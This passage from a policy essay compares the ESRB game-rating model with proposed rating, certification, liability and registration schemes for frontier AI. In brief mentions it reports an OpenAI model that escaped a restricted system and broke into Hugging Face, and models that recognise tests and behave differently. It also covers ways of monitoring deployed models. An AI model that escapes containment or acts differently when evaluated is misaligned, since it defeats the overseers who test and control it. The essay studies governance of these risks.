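Another proposal would let several private bodies compete, and would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they joined one certified by the government. California's SB 813, which Thomas described as pending in April, would similarly license private organisations to verify AI companies. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary, so the companies that most needed checking could stay out. Developers could also look for the most lenient verifier, which console publishers could never do.

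### Whether the threat of statute was credible

In 1994, senators had a bill, S. 1823, that proposed a commission and specified its powers and when it would close. Game executives could read the bill and see what the industry would have to do to avoid it. AI companies faced nothing so definite in September 2026. The president opposed federal legislation, Congress was at an impasse, and the accord contained only a vague reference to future laws.

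Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. But a bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The evidence so far suggests that the threat of a federal statute was weaker than in 1994, even though the possible harm was far greater.

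This helps to explain why the companies promised so little. As an invented example, suppose a strict law would cost a developer $1 billion, and signing the accord lowers the chance of that law passing from 10 percent to 8 percent. Signing is then worth $20 million to the company, so it should accept audits that cost an extra $5 million but refuse a compulsory testing period that costs $100 million in lost sales. The AI companies mostly promised in 2026 to keep doing what they were already doing, with better audits, whereas the game industry in 1994 paid for a new organisation and put labels on its products.

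The threat of executive action was much stronger. Lieberman and Kohl could not take Mortal Kombat off the shelves, but the Commerce Department had made Anthropic disable Fable 5 without any new law. A company that has been through that has good reason to stay on good terms with the White House. But because nobody wrote down what would satisfy the government, and both restrictions ended in private negotiations, the threat does not necessarily give companies a reason to build a good rating system.

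The companies also wanted different things. In 1994 every console maker hoped to avoid a federal commission, and Nintendo gave way once it saw that it could not stay out alone. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for federal rules, partly because a law would bind their competitors. Meta had doubts, and its chief executive could take them directly to the president. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", but Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so he may have wanted a different next step than Zuckerberg.

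## What carries over from games to frontier AI, and what does not

### An imagined model goes to the raters

Suppose the AI companies agreed to found a rating body that copied the ESRB as closely as possible. A developer finishes Heron, an imaginary frontier model, and submits it for a rating.

The developer completes a long questionnaire and sends recordings of Heron's most alarming test results. The questionnaire works about as well as it does for games. Staff can describe how they trained Heron, which tests they ran and what went wrong, and the rating body can fine the company for hiding something. The recordings are less useful. A game publisher can film its goriest scene because its own artists made it, but nobody at the developer wrote Heron's abilities. Heron might be able to help design a toxin without anyone at the company knowing, so even an honest submission could omit its most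 dangerous ability.

Three raters then review the material. A retired school principal can judge whether a beheading is "intense", because the ESRB wants to know what parents would think of it, but she can't judge whether Heron's instructions for growing a virus would work. The body would need specialists who could test Heron, and some would have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. The policy researcher Dean Ball expects such conflicts of interest among private overseers of AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His possible remedies include making staff sell their shares in the industry, barring recent industry employees from the overseers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The ESRB's rule that raters have no ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the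 subject.

The ESRB's parity review would carry over well. If Heron scored higher on every cyber test than an older model rated High, staff would have to justify giving Heron a lower rating.

The rating body gives Heron a High rating and adds the descriptors "cyberattacks" and "biology". Descriptors are useful here because a hospital's security manager and a public health official worry about different dangers, but neither is likely to be the one buying Heron.

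A console maker can keep an unrated game off its machine. Cloud providers and app stores could refuse Heron, but the developer could still sell access through its own website.

Two months after release, an outside researcher connects Heron to new hacking tools and finds that it can break into hospital networks. The rating body raises Heron's grade. If Heron runs only on servers the developer controls, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model for every customer at once. That is a better remedy than was available after Hot Coffee, when copies already sold stayed unchanged. If people have downloaded Heron's parameters, nobody can recall those copies.

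### Rating what a model could do

Someone rating a model has to predict what people will get it to do, which depends partly on what they add to it later. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to control models in use, describes how people can get more out of a model without retraining it by having it attempt a problem many times, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to software tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many. A rating therefore means little unless it states which tools the testers used and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities.

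This also makes it hard to decide which models need a rating. The ESRB never had to decide this for console games, because they all get a rating. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note on the bill, cites a projection that the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the law would have covered fewer and fewer of the models it was written for.

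Further training can change a model in unexpected ways. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) explains that a publicly available model trained on many samples of insecure computer code gets good at writing insecure code, but also advises users who are unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Researchers don't know why. A developer could therefore make a seemingly narrow change to a rated model and invalidate the rating without realising it. Hadfield also points out that outsiders who test a model over the internet can't easily tell whether the company later modified it, or which version answered a particular question.

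A single model can have too many versions to rate separately. If a company sold Heron on four cloud platforms, with three sets of tools and two safeguard settings, there would be 24 versions. Ball wrote that developers were changing their models almost weekly, and testing all 24 versions every week would take 1,248 assessments a year. No rating body would do this. It would have to test the most dangerous version it could think of and require a new rating after any major change, which leaves room for argument about what counts as major. Rating is harder still when models recognise a test and behave differently, which games have never done.

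Some criteria for AI are more precise than the ESRB's. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. Each test bank must contain at least 500 questions. A developer can calculate whether its model passes, which a game publisher cannot do with a word like "minimal". But developers must compile the banks themselves, and like any questionnaire, the banks cover only problems someone anticipated.

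### Who could refuse an unrated model

Ansari's study can help find a substitute for shops. It lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and cutting off access. It then considers how much each would help, depending on who was in charge.

| Who is in charge | Central | Supporting | Irrelevant | Impossible |
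|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One country's government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Ansari assigned these grades alone, and the counts weight minor and major controls equally. The gap between the top and bottom rows is still large enough to take seriously, and it fits the history of games, where ESRB ratings became close to compulsory when console makers required them.

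Cloud providers are the nearest equivalent to console makers. They know who their customers are, measure every request and can stop serving a model. They already add their own rules to other companies' models. Google's cloud platform, for example, scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. A cloud provider could require ratings in its contracts.

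A cloud provider has less reason to want ratings than Sony did. Sony needed families to trust a machine that also ran violent games, whereas cloud providers sell mostly to businesses, many of which want the most capable model available. Google also develops frontier models, so it would be enforcing ratings against both its competitors and itself. Console makers managed a similar conflict, since Nintendo sold its own games alongside those it licensed. The bigger difference is that publishers could not get around Nintendo's security chip, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to customers as well as through other companies' platforms.

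App stores could refuse an unrated chatbot, which would help with children's products. But they have little control over the businesses and programmers who connect to a model directly, as someone planning a cyberattack could.

Hadfield would make buyers responsible for checking that frontier models are registered. Under her proposal, developers would have to register these models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. A business that bought a model without checking its registration would face a penalty, as an employer does for failing to check that a new worker is allowed to work. Buyers' software might check the registration every time it used the model. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and the model would quickly lose its commercial customers.

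Registration is the best replacement for retailers' refusal to stock unrated games, because it does not depend on the goodwill of a few cloud companies and also covers foreign developers. But it needs a law, and it is not a rating, since a developer could register without passing any test. A government could start sooner by refusing to buy unrated models, which would put pressure on developers that want public contracts but very little on the rest.

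Insurers can also keep a product off the market. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits made insurance unaffordable or unobtainable for makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment, among others. But insurers were reacting to unpredictable courts, and they hindered useful products as well as dangerous ones. A trustworthy rating might help them tell careful developers from careless ones, though they would mostly be guessing until somebody had recorded which ratings go with which losses.

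### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Ball prefers to reward developers for joining. His proposal is a detailed version of the idea behind California's SB 813, which is to use competing private bodies. A government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. This safe harbour would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, such as one that escaped during testing and defrauded people.

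A developer that cares only about money should join when

p × min(D, W) > K

If certification protects a developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse, it is worth buying when it costs less per year than the developer's expected loss from those lawsuits. That loss is the yearly chance of losing a suit multiplied by the damages or the most the company could pay, whichever is smaller. Suppose certification costs $15 million a year and there is a 2 percent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment. A developer that could pay the full judgment has an expected loss of $40 million and should join. A start-up that could pay at most $100 million has an expected loss of only $2 million, so it should stay out, even if its model is just as dangerous. These figures are invented, but in general the protection attracts companies with a lot to lose and does little to attract poor and careless ones.

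It also limits what victims can recover. Ball answers that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster uses a telephone, and that the makers of a technology used for nearly everything can't pay for every misuse. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims. The telephone comparison is weaker than he thinks, because a phone company carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model may write them. One of his alternatives is more attractive. Developers would have full protection only up to a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but would let victims prove otherwise.

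The reward would also partly undermine insurers as gatekeepers. A developer that nobody can sue over misuse has less need for insurance against it, so an insurer has less power to demand a good rating.

### Models that nobody has to sell

Open-weight models bypass nearly all of these gatekeepers, and Ball notes that a malicious user can remove the models' safeguards, often with very little computing power. A rating of an open-weight model should therefore describe what the model can do without safeguards.

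Ansari concludes from other researchers' work that these models are catching up with the frontier, so the cloud platforms' rules will miss a growing share of AI use. A refusal by the platforms achieves less as the gap narrows.

A shop that refuses to sell a game to a 13-year-old does not expect the game to be free to everyone six months later, but refusing to host an AI model might only delay access to its capabilities. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones (an invented figure), and every cloud provider refuses to host a dangerous new closed model in January. By July, people could download an equally capable model. The delay would still be valuable, because companies could use those months to repair their software.

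Liability is an uncertain way to influence open-weight developers. Ball thinks it would burden them especially heavily, because a lawyer could always argue that a closed model would have allowed stricter safeguards. A safe harbour should therefore benefit them more than anyone else, and he suggests they could have their own standards. That protection might persuade an American company, but it would be less persuasive to a Chinese developer with little property that an American court could seize.

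Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. A game that never leaves the studio cannot harm a child, so the ESRB has no reason to review it. An AI company may use a powerful model for research before selling it, or may never sell it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did its damage by escaping a restricted system, and no buyer or shop could have refused it.

Ball's solution is to oversee the company instead of the individual model. An overseer could then examine internal models, research practices and security, and would not need to decide when an updated model counted as a new one. The European Union's AI Act also applies to internal models, with narrow exceptions, though Ansari finds that nobody has worked out in much detail what this requires once a model is running. On this point, a frontier rating body would have to depart completely from the ESRB, which rates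 products and does not assess how studios are run.

### Harm to people who did not choose the product

A game label works because the person who reads it can protect the person at risk. A parent who sees "Blood and Gore" on the box can decide not to buy the game. The people a frontier model could hurt most, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its computers to a cyberattack, will usually have had no part in choosing the model.

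Better information for buyers does not by itself prevent harm to other people. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by using a certain model, and its purchases help keep on the market a product that adds $3 million a year in expected damage to strangers. The company can understand the label perfectly and still buy the model. Some customers might even prefer a worse grade, because a Critical rating for cyberattacks identifies a very capable model, which is attractive to both security firms and criminals. Lieberman similarly worried in 1993 that publishers would use a violent rating to sell games, but a teenager who bought a bloody game because of its label endangered nobody else.

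Information can still help if it reaches someone with the power or motive to act. A hospital can update its systems when it learns that models have become better at attacking them. An insurer can raise its premiums, and a legislator can use a common scale to write a rule. In each case the label helps because another institution acts on it, so a rating scheme for catastrophic risk needs some connection to regulation, which the ESRB could do without.

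Free speech would probably be less of an obstacle than it was for violent games. The California law in Brown restricted games because of what they depicted, while a law requiring a company to test whether its model can break into a power station would address what the product does. The public interest in preventing such an attack is also stronger, and a working attack on real software is far better evidence than the word-completion tests that Justice Scalia mocked.

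The obstacle would remain, because much of what a model produces is text. A law that restricted what a chatbot could say about violence would look much like California's law on games. Companies may also challenge rules about design. Turner Lee describes how a federal judge in 2023 blocked a California law that required online services to estimate users' ages and give children strict privacy settings. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. A company could also challenge a compulsory warning label if it did not want the government to choose the wording on its product.

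Voluntary ratings helped defeat state laws on games because judges saw the ratings as a less restrictive way to protect children. AI companies could try the same argument, but it should be weaker for AI because ratings only advise buyers, which makes them a poor substitute for a rule meant to protect other people.

### When the rater is wrong

The ESRB can make mistakes without causing much harm. Harvard researchers judged that nearly half the Teen games they sampled were missing a content descriptor, and the main consequence was that some parents knew less than they should have about drugs or swearing in a game. If an AI rating body missed one model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic, even if the body had rated a hundred other models correctly.

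Hadfield and Clark give two examples of private checking that failed when much more was at stake. Credit rating agencies misjudged securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were shielded from liability for errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Boeing certified much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and the regulator had too little money to oversee that work properly. Two of the planes crashed. Both examples are closer to frontier AI than the ESRB is, because the mistakes harmed people who had never read a rating or a certificate.

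They conclude that the government should decide what the technical work must achieve and private experts should do it. Developers would have to hire a government-licensed private regulator. To prevent the misuse of models for biological weapons, for example, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which companies' methods justified high confidence that a model gave no significant help to terrorists. The testing companies would choose their own methods and compete on price and efficiency, and the government could take away the licence of any company that did poor work.

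Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. The proposal is nevertheless stricter than Ball's, since every developer would need a regulator, though it could choose which one. Parents can decide how much risk is acceptable in their own children's games, but Hadfield and Clark argue that elected governments should decide this for AI, because companies are not accountable to the people who would bear the risk.

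Finding mistakes after release is as important as avoiding them. Outsiders can't search a closed model as players searched San Andreas, so a rating body would depend more on companies reporting their own failures. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many businesses joined a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. American aviation has done better. Airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to a research organisation, which circulates them anonymously, so companies have less reason to fear embarrassment or a lawsuit. A frontier rating body should probably copy this system for honest errors and keep heavy fines for concealment.

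### Few firms, strong rivals and antitrust law

Frontier AI has so few developers that they could all meet in one room, as the game companies did in 1994. Ball considers this an advantage, because an overseer can get to know a handful of companies well. But having so few developers is a serious problem for anyone who wants private regulators to compete. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Even if five developers of equal size shared three regulators, a regulator with two clients would lose half its income if either left. The ESRB, by contrast, rates games for so many publishers that it can displease one and stay in business.

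Ball proposes a clever way to deter developers from choosing the most lenient body. If the government revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax certifier. The threat is weaker than it looks, though, because a government might hesitate to expose most of the AI industry to lawsuits over one developer's mistake. A single rating body, like the ESRB, would leave developers no more lenient body to choose, but it would need closer supervision to keep it from becoming slow or arrogant.

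AI developers are also in more of a hurry than game publishers. A publisher that waits for a rating loses little, since its competitors have to wait too. If closed-model developers delayed every release by three months for testing and open-weight developers did not, the closed models' lead would shrink by up to three months. This is an argument for short tests that begin during development.

Antitrust law poses a problem that the game industry only partly faced. An agreement among cloud providers to refuse unrated models could look like a boycott, which even the antitrust exemption in Lieberman's bill did not allow. Providers would run less legal risk if each decided independently to require a rating. Ball notes that developers also risk breaking antitrust law when they exchange safety information directly, and that a private overseer or the government could pass it between them. Turner Lee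 thinks social media companies would need either the FTC's assurance that it did not object or an exemption from Congress. She also warns that members of a self-governing body could make admission so burdensome that it kept out new competitors. This is a realistic danger for a rating body run by the largest AI companies.

### Why social media did not follow games

Social media companies faced angry parents and hostile senators for years without creating a ratings board like the ESRB. Turner Lee gives several reasons. The platforms differ from one another much more than games do. LinkedIn, for example, is for professional contacts, while Discord developed around gaming. Users make nearly all the content, so there is no finished product for a rater to watch. The companies also face less pressure to act voluntarily because a federal law protects them from most lawsuits over what users post,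 and their trade association, NetChoice, has used the First Amendment to stop several state laws.

One AI model may write software, tutor a child and give advice on a divorce, so a single grade will not fit all its uses. Its answers depend on what the user types, which makes it more like a social platform than a game on a disc. But AI companies have fewer excuses than social platforms, because a developer trains its model and can change the model's behaviour directly. A rating body could start with a narrow subject, such as biological weapons, where models are easier to compare.

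Turner Lee still wants social media companies to create an independent body with members from industry, government and civil society. She thinks regulation will be needed too, and that the companies may have waited too long because the public no longer trusts them. Facebook's experience suggests that waiting for customers to punish a company is not enough. It lost $134 billion in market value after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal but regained all of it within about two months. AI companies have an advantage if they act before a comparable scandal, because people might still believe that a rating was more than an attempt to repair their image.

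### In defence of a voluntary scheme

Ansari gives self-regulation a low grade but defines it narrowly, as companies making commitments without an independent certifier, so the grade is a weaker argument against copying the ESRB than it first appears. Under that definition, Ansari grades three technical methods of proving how a company runs its model "impossible" because nobody would be there to verify the proof. Ansari says that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise those grades. An industry-run rating body with its own testers would supply at least part of the missing verification, provided outsiders believed that the testers were independent.

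A voluntary rating body could also get help from platforms. The ESRB was the game industry's own rating body, and platforms supported it by refusing unrated games. This arrangement combines the bottom and top rows of Ansari's table. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each required a rating before hosting a frontier model, the rating body would gain much of the platforms' power over customers and access without waiting for Congress.

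Ansari even thinks voluntary agreement works best for one task, which is letting outsiders see the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Companies now handle this so differently that a single legal rule would be hard to write. Anthropic offers several ways to display the reasoning, while OpenAI shows only summaries. The companies could agree on a common practice and revise it as their models changed. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

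Developers now grade themselves on scales that can't be compared. Supporters can also fairly argue that a common scale, applied by people who do not work for the developer, would be an improvement even if it had no legal force and missed some dangers. It would give raters experience and produce a record of which tests predicted real trouble. If Congress later wanted a licensed system like Hadfield and Clark's, it could license an existing rating organization.

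This is a good case for starting a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't show that one would be enough. The rating body could do almost nothing about a foreign open-weight model or a model that a company did not release, and its existence might make legislators less willing to deal with either. Its founders could reduce that risk by publishing a list of the models they could not test.
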